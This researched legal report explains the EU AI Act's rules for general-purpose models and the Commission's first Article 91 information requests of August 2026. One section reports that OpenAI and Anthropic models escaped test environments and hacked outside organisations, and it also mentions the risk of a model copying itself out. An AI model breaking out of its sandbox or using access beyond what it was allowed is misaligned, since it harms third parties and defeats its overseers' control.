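# Legal basis and procedure of the European Commission's first AI Act information requests

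## The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and who enforces them

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Chapter V of the Act sets rules for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products. In August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, sent its first formal requests for information to such companies under Article 91.

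EU policymakers at first meant to regulate only applications of AI, but they extended the law to the underlying models after the public launch of ChatGPT in 2022, according to Bertuzzi's Euronews article *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*. The Act therefore has separate rules for AI systems and for models. AI systems are working applications, such as a chatbot or a CV-sorting tool. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sorts them into four risk levels, from banned practices down to uses with little or no risk. ChatGPT is a system that runs on GPT models, so different articles apply to ChatGPT and to those models, even though one company makes both.

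### Models, providers and systemic risk

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament's research service, gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples of general-purpose models.

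The AI Act sets no numerical threshold for "significant generality", so the European Commission set one in guidelines. It is based on the number of floating-point operations, or arithmetic steps, used to train a model, which is a rough guide to how capable the model will be. The Commission considers a model general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 of these operations and if it can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video.

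The provider of a general-purpose model is the company or person that develops it, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for the model. "Placing on the market" means making the model available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists several ways to do this, including downloads, cloud services, integration into an application, and an API (an interface through which other companies' software can call the model). Article 2, as marked up in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers that place models on the EU market, whether they are in the EU or in a third country.

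Under the Act, a company that builds a product on a model is a downstream provider. If a French firm builds a legal research tool on an American laboratory's model, the French firm is the provider of the tool. The laboratory normally remains the provider of the model, so Chapter V applies to the laboratory.

Some models are subject to extra duties because they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. These risks are specific to the most capable models and could spread at scale. They significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's *Article 51* page lists two ways a model can enter this class. It may have "high-impact capabilities", or the Commission may decide, based on criteria in an annex to the Act, that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission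 can make this decision on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts that advises it.

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced general-purpose models have shown. Because this standard changes as models advance and is awkward to apply to a new model, the Act also presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. This threshold is a hundred times the guideline figure for a general-purpose model. Ten thousand chips running in parallel, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach it in a little under twelve days.

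A provider whose model exceeds the threshold may contest the classification by showing, from the model's actual capabilities, that it presents no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A model below the threshold can still be classified as posing systemic risk, either through its capabilities or by designation. The Commission can also change the threshold as hardware and algorithms improve. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a widely used guide to the Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that it will meet it. The duty can therefore arise during training.

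### What providers must do

The European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out the basic duties. Every provider, subject to an exception for open-source models, must write technical documentation for its model and keep it up to date. The documentation describes how the company trained and tested the model and gives the results of its evaluations, and Annex XI of the Act sets the minimum contents. The provider does not routinely share this documentation outside the company, but prepares it in case the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory arm for these models, or a national authority asks for it. A request under Article 91 is one way to obtain it.

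Providers must give downstream developers a separate set of documents. These must give developers a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enough information to meet their own obligations under the Act. Providers may protect trade secrets and intellectual property when sharing these documents.

Two further duties concern training data. The provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect the reservations of rights holders who do not want their works mined for data. The provider must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, following a template from the AI Office. This summary is the only item in Article 53 that the Act requires a provider to make public, which partly explains why a regulator would need the power to request the rest.

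Providers of free and open-source models do not have to produce the technical documentation or the information for downstream developers if they publish the model's parameters, architecture and usage information and the licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model. They must still have the copyright policy and publish the summary. The exception does not apply to models with systemic risk. Article 53 also requires all providers, including those of open-source models, to cooperate with the Commission and national authorities.

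Before releasing a model, providers from outside the EU must appoint, by written mandate, an authorised representative established in the Union (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*). The representative keeps a copy of the technical documentation for ten years, gives the AI Office the information it needs and cooperates with it. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the representative must end the mandate and tell the AI Office if the provider breaks the rules. Open-source models are again exempt unless they have systemic risk. Requiring a representative gives the Commission a contact inside the EU for the American and Chinese companies that build many of the leading models.

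Article 55 adds the duties for models with systemic risk. According to the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, the provider must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including risks that arise during development;
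- keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on against cyberattack.

The article does not name the risks. The European Commission's notice opening enforcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), gives examples: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and threats to fundamental rights.

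### The Code of Practice

Duties such as "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" leave a lot open. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in the detail, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Independent experts, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drafted it, and the Commission endorsed it in 2025. Signing is voluntary. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories; Meta, as Bertuzzi notes, declined. (A different code, on labelling AI-generated content, has more than 180 signatories and concerns other articles of the Act.)

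A signatory can rely on the Code to demonstrate that it complies with Articles 53 and 55, but the Code does not create a "presumption of conformity". EU product law often gives this presumption to companies that follow an official standard, which means that the authorities treat them as compliant unless they can show otherwise. Harmonised European standards would have that effect under the AI Act. EU lawmakers confirmed that the Code does not in a recital to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which describes the legal effect of such codes as limited. A provider that neither signs the Code nor follows a harmonised standard must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

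In guidelines quoted by the Future of Life Institute, the Commission promised to focus its enforcement against signatories on "monitoring their adherence to the code of practice" and offered them "increased trust". The practical benefit of signing is that a company knows roughly which standard the AI Office will apply, while a non-signatory like Meta has to propose its own and defend it.

### Who enforces the rules

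Article 88 gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce Chapter V", which contains the rules for general-purpose models, and directs it to entrust the work to the AI Office (activeMind.legal, *Article 88*). The AI Office has no separate legal existence. Article 3 defines it as a function of the Commission and adds that every reference to the AI Office in the Act means the Commission, so a request from the AI Office is legally a request from the Commission.

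Under this part of the Act, the Commission can request documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model directly (Article 92), and request measures up to and including withdrawal of a model from the market (Article 93). It can also impose fines (Article 101).

National authorities, by contrast, supervise most AI systems. Each member state had until 2 August 2025 to designate a market surveillance authority, which checks systems already on sale, and a single point of contact. Marcelin found that by March 2026 the Commission's list of contact points had eight entries for 27 member states. One advantage of centralising the supervision of models is that it does not depend on those appointments.

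National authorities generally supervise AI systems, but the European Data Protection Supervisor handles those that EU institutions use. The AI Office also supervises many AI systems whose maker, or another company in the same group, developed the underlying model, as well as systems built into the very large online platforms and search engines that the EU's Digital Services Act covers. When the AI Office looks into one of these systems, it acts under Article 75 and the articles that follow it, which have their own rules on information requests.

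Other bodies cannot act on a model themselves, but they can prompt the Commission to do so. A national authority may ask the Commission to use its powers where that is necessary and proportionate for the authority's own work. Downstream providers may complain about the company whose model they build on, and the AI Office has opened a dedicated channel for them and a tool for whistleblowers. The scientific panel, which has 60 members, can issue a "qualified alert" about a risky model if a simple majority supports it. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93, according to the Future of Life Institute.

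### Start dates and the 2026 amendments

Providers have had to comply with their duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026. For models already on the market by 2 August 2025, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. During the first year, the Commission expected providers to collaborate informally with the AI Office's technical staff, as it explained in a notice reproduced in SCAI's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A request sent later in August 2026 could therefore concern a duty that had already applied to the provider for a year.

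A week before that date, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026. The Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems in certain regulated products. It also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, with effect from 2 December 2026, widened the AI Office's authority over AI systems, and reduced some duties for smaller companies.

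The delay does not extend to general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026). The European Commission's consolidated version of the Act labels passages that the Omnibus added or changed. The Commission's *Article 91* page, on information requests, and *Article 101* page, on fines, have no such labels, so the first requests rest on the wording that lawmakers adopted in 2024.

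It is doubtful that the AI Office has enough people to use these powers widely. Bertuzzi describes its resources as limited and notes that it competes with private companies for scarce AI talent, so the Commission is turning to the scientific panel and specialist AI safety firms for help. A small office has to set priorities, and people were already arguing over them when enforcement opened. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation, told Euronews that the Commission should not focus its enforcement solely on cyberattacks and loss of control, and should also ask whether providers had adequately considered risks to fundamental rights and society. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the AI Office to avoid "niche concerns" and align with the priorities of the Commission's platform regulators.

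## What the Commission asked in August 2026, and whom it asked

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. The date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, an analysis by Mätzler that the IAPP, an association for privacy and AI governance professionals, published in December. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm, Prighter, represents providers of general-purpose models, so the account comes from someone close to the companies that had to answer. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", a term with a specific meaning in other EU laws.

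News reports from the same week fit this date. In an interview published on Wednesday 26 August in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president in charge of technology policy, said that the Commission had used its new AI Act powers for the first time that week. A spokesman confirmed the requests the same day, according to Borak's (2026) report for the regulatory news service MLex, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

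Some accounts give one of two later dates for the requests. Virkkunen posted about the Commission's action on LinkedIn over the weekend of 29 and 30 August, according to an AFP report in The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). That is probably why some accounts say the Commission sent the requests on Saturday the 29th. Other articles, such as *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026), give 1 September, when the Commission spoke about the requests publicly.

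### The incidents of summer 2026

In July, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had escaped a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. At the end of the month, Anthropic said its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests that should have kept them away from real systems. Borak also mentions a hacking incident involving models from Meta.

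The Commission knew about the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents before the public did. Foo's Reuters report of 31 July, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, quotes officials who said that both companies had briefed them privately and would send more information. One official said the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally". The Commission could not yet compel an answer, because its powers to do so began two days later.

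The hacks only partly explain the August requests. Agence Europe reported that Virkkunen had pointed out, before the powers took effect, that requests for information would become mandatory in August. Half of the questions concerned copyright, which the AI Office and the larger developers had disagreed about for months. The Commission also did not present the requests as an inquiry into the hacks. When journalists asked about the incidents on 1 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that it took such events very seriously and was in close contact with the companies, but gave no details of those discussions. Several of the safety questions, however, directly concerned what had gone wrong in July.

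### Questions about safety and security

Some providers of the most advanced models had to describe how they protect, test and monitor those models. Virkkunen listed these subjects in the Euractiv interview and again in two speeches in October.

The Commission first asked whether the companies had good cybersecurity and good physical protection for the infrastructure their models run on. Virkkunen said the main concern was how they prevent people or an AI from stealing a model. A thief would want the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the provider's safeguards. Theft by an AI presumably covers both someone using an AI to hack the developer and a model copying itself out of the developer's systems.

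According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), an article on the technology site The Next Web, Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October that the security questions included whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. This safeguard failed in OpenAI's case. The panel held a special meeting that day on incidents of loss of control, according to the European Commission's page on the panel.

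A second group of questions concerned outside evaluators, meaning researchers or specialist firms that test a model without working for its developer. The Commission asked how much access they get and what the developer does with outside safety recommendations. Article 55's duty to evaluate models does not mention outside evaluators, so a provider could argue that its own staff can do this work. The answers would show the AI Office how far each company relies on its own judgement. On 14 October, Commissioner Virkkunen said that global competition was so fierce that companies did not seem to spend enough time and resources on testing, according to an AFP report, Noovo Info's *L’UE s’inquiète d’une course à l’IA au détriment de la sécurité* (2026).

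The Commission also asked how developers monitor the use of a model once it is available to the public. This matters for the duty to report serious incidents, because a company that does not monitor use will often miss incidents it has to report.

All three subjects fall under Article 55, and Mätzler confirms from the providers' side that companies whose models have systemic risk received additional questions on that article. The requests also seem to have covered more basic matters. Mätzler infers from them that the AI Office expects providers to have checked whether their models count as general-purpose or as posing systemic risk, written the technical documentation, and appointed a representative. On this reading, the Office also expects them to have signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply with the Code's three chapters.

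Virkkunen did not mention discrimination, manipulation or other effects on fundamental rights in her public descriptions of the safety questions. Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology had asked the Commission not to neglect those risks when enforcement began. The questionnaires may well have covered them.

### Questions about copyright and training data

The Commission sent the other set of requests to more than 30 companies, according to Euractiv, to ask how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen told the outlet that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the form summarising their training data, as well as those that had not answered its informal questions about copyright.

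The first criterion is easy to apply because providers must publish the summary, so the AI Office can see who has not done so without the company's cooperation. That may help to explain how such a small office could write to so many companies within its first month. According to the headline of Agence Europe's report, 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety.

Many developers had given little or nothing. Earlier in 2026, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* found that open-source providers such as Hugging Face had published detailed templates, while the leading commercial developers offered only broad descriptions without naming specific sources. Bertuzzi (2026) reported for MLex that an AI Office official had complained in March that larger providers were hesitant to share information, including through the summary, although some smaller ones had been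 forthcoming. The summary is meant to help authors, publishers and other rights holders assess whether a developer trained on their work.

A missing summary does not prove a breach, because older models have extra time and a company that has released nothing since 2 August 2025 may not owe one yet. A company may also believe that its model falls below the threshold for a general-purpose model. Before the Commission can say whether a company is late, it needs to know when the company released the model and how much computing power went into training it, and a request for information is a natural way to find out.

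A developer that filled in the template in vague terms may have fallen short of the Act's standard, but it would not meet Virkkunen's first criterion because it has published a summary. It could still have received a request if it had ignored the informal questions. It is unclear from Virkkunen's account whether the Commission also wrote to companies only because their summaries were vague.

### Who received the requests

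The Commission did not name the recipients in August. Virkkunen said only that they were located across the world, and the spokesman Borak cites said they were in the United States, Europe and Asia. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, and none replied immediately.

Reports differ on what "more than 30" covers. Euractiv uses it for the copyright requests and treats the safety requests as separate. The Star and Borak use it for all the companies that received requests. Both can be right if the developers that received safety questions were also asked about copyright. Mätzler mentions "additional questions" for providers of models with systemic risk, which suggests that all the companies received a common set of questions and the providers of the most advanced models received extra ones. It is unclear how many companies received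 the extra questions.

Some providers of advanced models received no safety questions. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the request did not concern every provider because the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with some of them in recent months. This fits the approach the Commission describes on its AI Act help site. Since 2025 the AI Office has held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers about how they assess and reduce systemic risks. It regards these talks as "a first tool of choice" and planned to continue them after August.

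So a company's absence from the list may mean that it had already told the AI Office what the office wanted to know. It is weak evidence about the quality of the company's safety practices. Receiving a request is also not an accusation. AFP's report in The Star describes the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. *More than 30 AI companies were covered*, an article that draws on the Italian news agency ANSA, reports that Regnier stressed on 1 September that the Commission was still at the stage of asking for information and that its dialogue with the companies continued.

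This way of choosing recipients gives providers a reason to talk to the AI Office early, because they can hope to avoid a formal request, with its deadline and its warning about fines. But the Commission has not promised that early talks will prevent a request, and they soon failed to do so for the two companies at the centre of the summer's incidents.

### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had recently been in touch with OpenAI and Anthropic about the cybersecurity risks of their models. It would not say whether they had received formal requests, but by October the press was reporting that they had. *KI-Angriffe* (2026), from the German news agency dpa-AFX, reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from both companies after the attacks. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab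 incidents* (2026) described the cases as an investigation into agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's summary of the Euronews report, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent requests.

It is unclear whether these requests belong to the August round. The strongest evidence for a later round is *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), an article on a Bloomberg report from December. Citing people familiar with the matter, it dates the requests to October and reports that the Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU. Those questions concern particular events, whereas the August questions, as Virkkunen described them, concerned companies' general practices. A later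 round would also fit Virkkunen's August statement about leaving out providers in close dialogue with the Commission, because OpenAI and Anthropic had been reporting to it since July.

Other evidence points to August. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said that the AI Office had sent requests on "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", the same three subjects as in August. Virkkunen did not name any companies, but press reports connected the remark with OpenAI and Anthropic. Five days earlier, Virkkunen had told the scientific panel that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world, a group that includes both companies. The news about the two companies came out in October, so Bloomberg's sources or the journalists who retold the story could have confused the date of the reports with the date of the letters.

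It is also possible that the two companies received both general questions in August and questions about the hacks some weeks later. A separate, narrower round in October is more likely on the evidence, but none of the Commission statements quoted in these reports includes the date the requests were sent. In December a spokesperson told Bloomberg only that the Commission had sent requests to the two companies and was assessing their replies.

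The difference matters legally because each request under Article 91 must state its own purpose and set its own time limit, and a company can be at fault only for its answer to the questions it received. If OpenAI and Anthropic received their first requests in October, the August deadlines never applied to them. The subject of the questions also matters, because lawyers dispute whether the Act covers models that a company is still testing. That dispute affects a question about what happened during a test in July much more than one about how a provider protects a model already on the market.

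## What a request for information is under Article 91

Under Article 91(1) of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model for the documentation the provider drew up under Articles 53 and 55. It may also ask for "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether the provider complies with the Act.

The Commission can use this power when it is assessing compliance, even if it does not suspect a breach. It can therefore put the same questions to more than 30 companies without having evidence against any of them. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the procedural regulation for model evaluations and fines, also allows the Commission to use its powers over providers before it opens proceedings. An older EU power over drug companies is narrower. Under *Chapter II Infringement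 Procedure*, part of an EU regulation on medicines, the Commission can ask a company only about an alleged infringement, and only after a request from the EU's medicines agency.

Article 91 also limits the Commission to questioning the provider and, under paragraph 1, to asking about the provider's own compliance. By contrast, Article 67 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, lets the Commission also question other businesses that may know about a suspected infringement, including a platform's auditors (the article is reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*). Under the AI Act, the Commission cannot use a compliance request to make Hugging Face describe how OpenAI's models broke in, or to make an outside testing firm hand over its findings. (Hugging Face also develops models, but a request to it could only concern its own compliance.) The Commission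 has to ask the developer, as it did in August when it wanted to know how much access outside evaluators get.

### Existing documents and additional information

According to the European Commission's FAQ, a provider's technical documentation covers the model's architecture, training process, training and testing data, computing resources and energy consumption. The provider's other existing documents are those written for downstream developers and, if the model has systemic risk, records of adversarial testing and serious incidents.

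The Commission can ask for all of this as existing documentation. On the natural reading of Article 91, the word "necessary" applies only to the additional information. That makes sense especially for the technical documentation, which the law already required the provider to prepare for the regulator.

Additional information is a much wider category that includes answers nobody has written down yet. Article 101, in the European Commission's text, penalises failure to comply with a request "for a document or for information", which treats the two as different. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier called the August requests questionnaires, according to The Star, so they probably relied heavily on the power to request additional information.

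The Commission can get little information from some providers except by requesting it. For example, an open-source developer that is exempt from the technical documentation requirement has few existing documents to hand over. Lawfare notes that, under the Commission's guidelines, companies that have not signed the Code of Practice are likely to receive more information requests than signatories and will have to give more detail.

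The same safety report can be existing documentation for one model and additional information for another. Suppose a company wrote a report on its adversarial tests before it released a model. If the model has systemic risk, Article 55 requires the company to document such tests, so the Commission can ask for the report as existing documentation. If the model has no systemic risk, Article 55 does not apply. The Commission would then have to request the report as additional information and be able to explain why it needs it, unless the report belongs to the technical documentation under Article 53. If a provider covered by Article 55 truthfully replies that it never wrote a report, it has answered the question but also revealed a likely breach.

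The provider of a model with systemic risk should already have a written record of any serious incident. A near miss may have left no record, though, and a company may disagree that an incident was serious enough to need one. Even if only a few employees remember an incident, the Commission can ask what happened, provided that it needs the answer to assess compliance. The company then has to find out from its staff and write an account. The Commission probably cannot use Article 91 to interview the engineer who was on duty, because the article does not mention oral explanations, whereas the medicines regulation expressly covers "written or oral explanations".

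Article 91 probably does not let the Commission require a provider to run a new experiment. If the Commission asks whether a model can escape from a particular test environment, and the provider has never tested this, the provider has no result to supply. The Commission could argue that the provider broke Article 55, which requires state-of-the-art evaluations, by not running the test already, but that would not turn a request for information into an order to run it. The Act also gives the Commission a separate power to test models, and the Commission could avoid the conditions on that power if Article 91 covered experiments.

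A request for a calculation is easier to justify, because the company would only be putting information it already has into another form. For example, a company that has the logs of a training run can add up the operations to find out whether it crossed the threshold for systemic risk.

### Informal questions and structured dialogue

Paragraph 2 allows but does not require the AI Office to start a "structured dialogue" with a provider before sending a request, so providers have no right to one. Article 91 does not specify how the dialogue should work or how long it should last.

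The AI Office also asks questions informally, through technical compliance dialogues. These began before this part of the Act applied, so the early ones cannot have been structured dialogues under Article 91. The Commission's help page, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, explains that the Commission may use its formal powers where these talks are not sufficient. It is unclear when, if ever, an informal dialogue becomes a structured one. The procedural regulation treats an invitation to a structured dialogue as a distinct step, and its rules on limitation periods list such invitations separately from requests for documents or information. A company would therefore expect the AI Office to tell it when it is being invited to a structured dialogue.

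The Commission does not need to state a legal basis or warn about fines when it asks an informal question. A company that ignores the question does not breach Article 91, but it still takes a risk, because Article 53 requires providers to cooperate with the Commission and the Commission can follow up with a formal request. It did so in August with several companies that had ignored its informal questions about copyright.

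### Requests prompted by the scientific panel

Under paragraph 3, the scientific panel can ask the Commission to send a request, but it cannot demand information from a provider itself. *Recital 163* explains that the panel needs a way to get information so that it can support the AI Office's monitoring and alert the Office to dangerous models.

A 2025 implementing regulation on the panel sets out the procedure. According to Springlex's online copy, *Article 15 Request for assistance of the AI Office* (2025), the request must come from a rapporteur, a panel member whom the secretariat has appointed for a particular task. At least one third of the members, or 20 of the 60, must authorise it. This threshold is lower than the simple majority needed for a qualified alert, which is sensible if the experts need information before deciding whether to issue an alert.

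The rapporteur must state the purpose of the request and name everyone who contributed to it. The rapporteur must also show that the task would be impossible without the information and that the panel is asking for no more material or detail than the task needs.

The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. Springlex's *Article 16 Processing the request for assistance* adds that the Office can ask the panel for more details, and that the two weeks start only when the request is complete. If the Office agrees, it "may prepare a decision" for the Commission to send a request to the provider and share the reply with the panel. If it refuses, it must give the panel its reasons. It also reports regularly to the AI Board, where the member states are represented, on these requests and what it did with them.

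For a provider, the two kinds of request differ mainly in purpose. An ordinary request must help assess the provider's compliance, whereas a request under paragraph 3 must support the panel's work. The panel might want to know how dangerous a model is even if nobody thinks its provider has broken a rule.

Paragraph 3 seems to contain a drafting error. It cites Article 68(2) for the panel's tasks, but the European Commission's *Article 92* page cites that provision for the criteria that independent experts must meet. Lawmakers almost certainly meant Article 68(3), which the implementing regulation cites for the tasks.

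National authorities can also prompt a request under Article 88, but the Commission still decides whether to write to the provider.

### What a request must contain

Paragraph 4 lists what the Commission must include in every request:

- the legal basis;
- the purpose;
- the information it requires;
- the period for supplying it;
- the fines under Article 101 for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

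The legal basis shows the company which rules apply. The AI Office also supervises some AI systems under Article 75, so a company that makes both a chatbot and the model behind it needs to know which one the request concerns. The purpose matters most when the Commission wants additional information, because a provider cannot judge whether a question is necessary unless it knows what the Commission is trying to find out. Checking whether the provider protects its model weights as Article 55 requires would be a much more useful statement of purpose than checking "compliance with the AI Act", which is too general to help much.

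The Commission must specify what information it requires because the provider risks a fine for an incomplete answer and can only tell whether its answer is complete if the question is clear. Article 91 lets the Commission set the deadline for replying, whereas the medicines regulation guarantees companies at least four weeks.

Paragraph 4 requires the Commission to warn a provider about fines for wrong or incomplete answers. It does not require a warning about fines for failing to answer, although Article 101 allows those too.

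### Who must answer

Paragraph 5 requires the provider or its representative to "supply the information requested". For a company, the reply must come from people authorised to represent it by law or under its statutes. The procedural regulation requires replies to be submitted digitally with a qualified electronic signature, which EU law treats as equivalent to a handwritten one.

A provider outside the EU can reply through its authorised representative. Some firms specialise in this work, including Mätzler's.

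A lawyer may also reply, but the client remains "fully responsible" if the information is incomplete, incorrect or misleading. One reason is that the lawyer usually depends on the client for the facts and cannot check how a model was trained. Another is that Article 101 allows the Commission to fine providers, not outside law firms. If responsibility passed to the lawyer, a company could avoid a fine by having its lawyers send a false answer. The DSA has an almost identical rule.

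### How a request differs from an evaluation or a measure

When the Commission requests information, it relies on what the provider tells it. Article 92 also allows it to examine the model directly or appoint independent experts to do so. The AI Office can evaluate a model only after consulting the AI Board, and only to check compliance when the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks.

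According to the procedural regulation, the access may include the source code, the model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, up to everything the provider's own employees can use. The Commission may also require the provider to turn off logging of what the evaluators do, because the provider might otherwise learn which weaknesses they were looking for.

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can request that a provider take measures to comply with the basic duties in Articles 53 and 54, take measures to reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider commits during a structured dialogue to reducing a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter.

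The AI Office will probably often use these powers in the order Lawfare describes, escalating from information to evaluation to measures, but the Act does not always require that order. The Office can investigate a systemic risk under Article 92 without first sending a request for information, and the Commission can request compliance with Article 53 without first evaluating the model. Only measures to reduce a systemic risk require a prior evaluation, which must have raised a "serious and substantiated concern".

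Article 93 does not mention measures to comply with Article 55, which sets the duties on testing, incidents and cybersecurity. This gap could matter for the safety questions. If a provider's reply shows that it skipped the adversarial testing that Article 55 requires, the Commission cannot simply order it to run the tests the way it could order a company to complete its technical documentation. It would have to evaluate the model itself, start proceedings for a fine, or consider the much harsher step of restricting the model.

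### The "simple request" label

The title of the August letters, "Simple request for information", comes from EU competition law. Since 2004, Article 18 of Regulation 1/2003 has allowed the Commission to ask for information in competition cases "by simple request or by decision" (Better Regulation's *Article 18 Requests for information*). A simple request is a letter. The Commission can fine a company for answering it with false information, but not for leaving it unanswered. A request by decision is legally binding, and the Commission can fine a company that ignores it or impose periodic penalty payments, which build up until the company complies. The Commission often sends simple requests to companies that it is not investigating, such as a suspect's customers or competitors.

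The DSA makes the same distinction. Article 91 of the AI Act provides for only one kind of request, and its required contents closely match those of a simple request under the DSA:

| What the Commission must state | DSA simple request | DSA request by decision | AI Act, Article 91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis, purpose, information required and period | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fines | For incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | All fines under the DSA's Article 74 | For incorrect, incomplete or misleading information |
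| Periodic penalty payments | No | Yes | No |
| Right to review by the Court of Justice | No | Yes | No |

Competition law requires a simple request to mention penalties for "incorrect or misleading" information, while the DSA and the AI Act both add "incomplete". Lawmakers seem to have taken the DSA's paragraph on simple requests and left out the one on decisions. But they did not limit the fines to those for simple requests. Article 101 allows fines for any failure to comply with a request under Article 91, so a provider could be fined for ignoring something that looks like a simple request.

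The label may therefore be only a title. AI Office staff writing their first requests could easily have borrowed a template from colleagues who enforce the DSA. On this view, every request under Article 91 is binding from the start, whatever the Commission calls it. This fits Virkkunen's earlier remark, reported by Agence Europe, that requests would become mandatory in August. A "request" can be binding, since Article 93 uses the same word and the Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request to withdraw its model. The medicines regulation also has only one kind of request.

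Paragraph 5 also gives this view less support than it seems to. It states that the provider "shall supply" the information, which sounds like a duty to answer every request, but the DSA uses the same words for both of its kinds of request, including the simple request.

Alternatively, the Commission may have chosen the label deliberately and may see Article 91 as a two-step power. In its report on the August requests, Euractiv wrote that if a company does not reply, the Commission can send a new request, and the company then risks a fine for not answering. Euractiv did not attribute this explanation to Virkkunen or cite a provision, but its article was based on an interview with her, so it may reflect the Commission's thinking. The lack of a warning about silence in paragraph 4 also supports this reading, since it would be odd to fine a company for not answering if the Commission had only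 warned it about answering badly.

The Commission's own regulations are inconclusive. The rules on the scientific panel mention a "decision" to issue a request under Article 91, which suggests that a request can take the form of a decision, but the phrase could also refer only to the Commission's internal approval of the letter. The procedural regulation, which the Commission adopted a month before the August requests, provides for a decision when the Commission wants access to a model, but not when it requests information. This is only weak evidence against the two-step reading, because the Commission adopted that regulation under provisions on evaluations and fines and may not have had the authority to create a new kind of information request in it.

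The most plausible explanation is that the Commission accepts that the Act contains only one kind of request, but still prefers to send a second, firmer one before it fines anyone for not replying. This would fit Article 101, Euractiv's account and the office's stated preference for dialogue. The label could also help the Commission in court. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, the Court of Justice can review all Commission decisions under the Act, so a company may find it harder to challenge a letter that the Commission has not called a decision.

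Mätzler writes that the request was "not as simple as the title may suggest". A provider would have been unwise to rely on the title and ignore the request, since a letter's heading cannot change Article 101. The title could still help a company that did not reply, because the Commission can only fine a provider that acted intentionally or negligently. A company that knew the term from competition law could argue that it had reason to think an answer was optional.

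## Which models and activities the requests can reach

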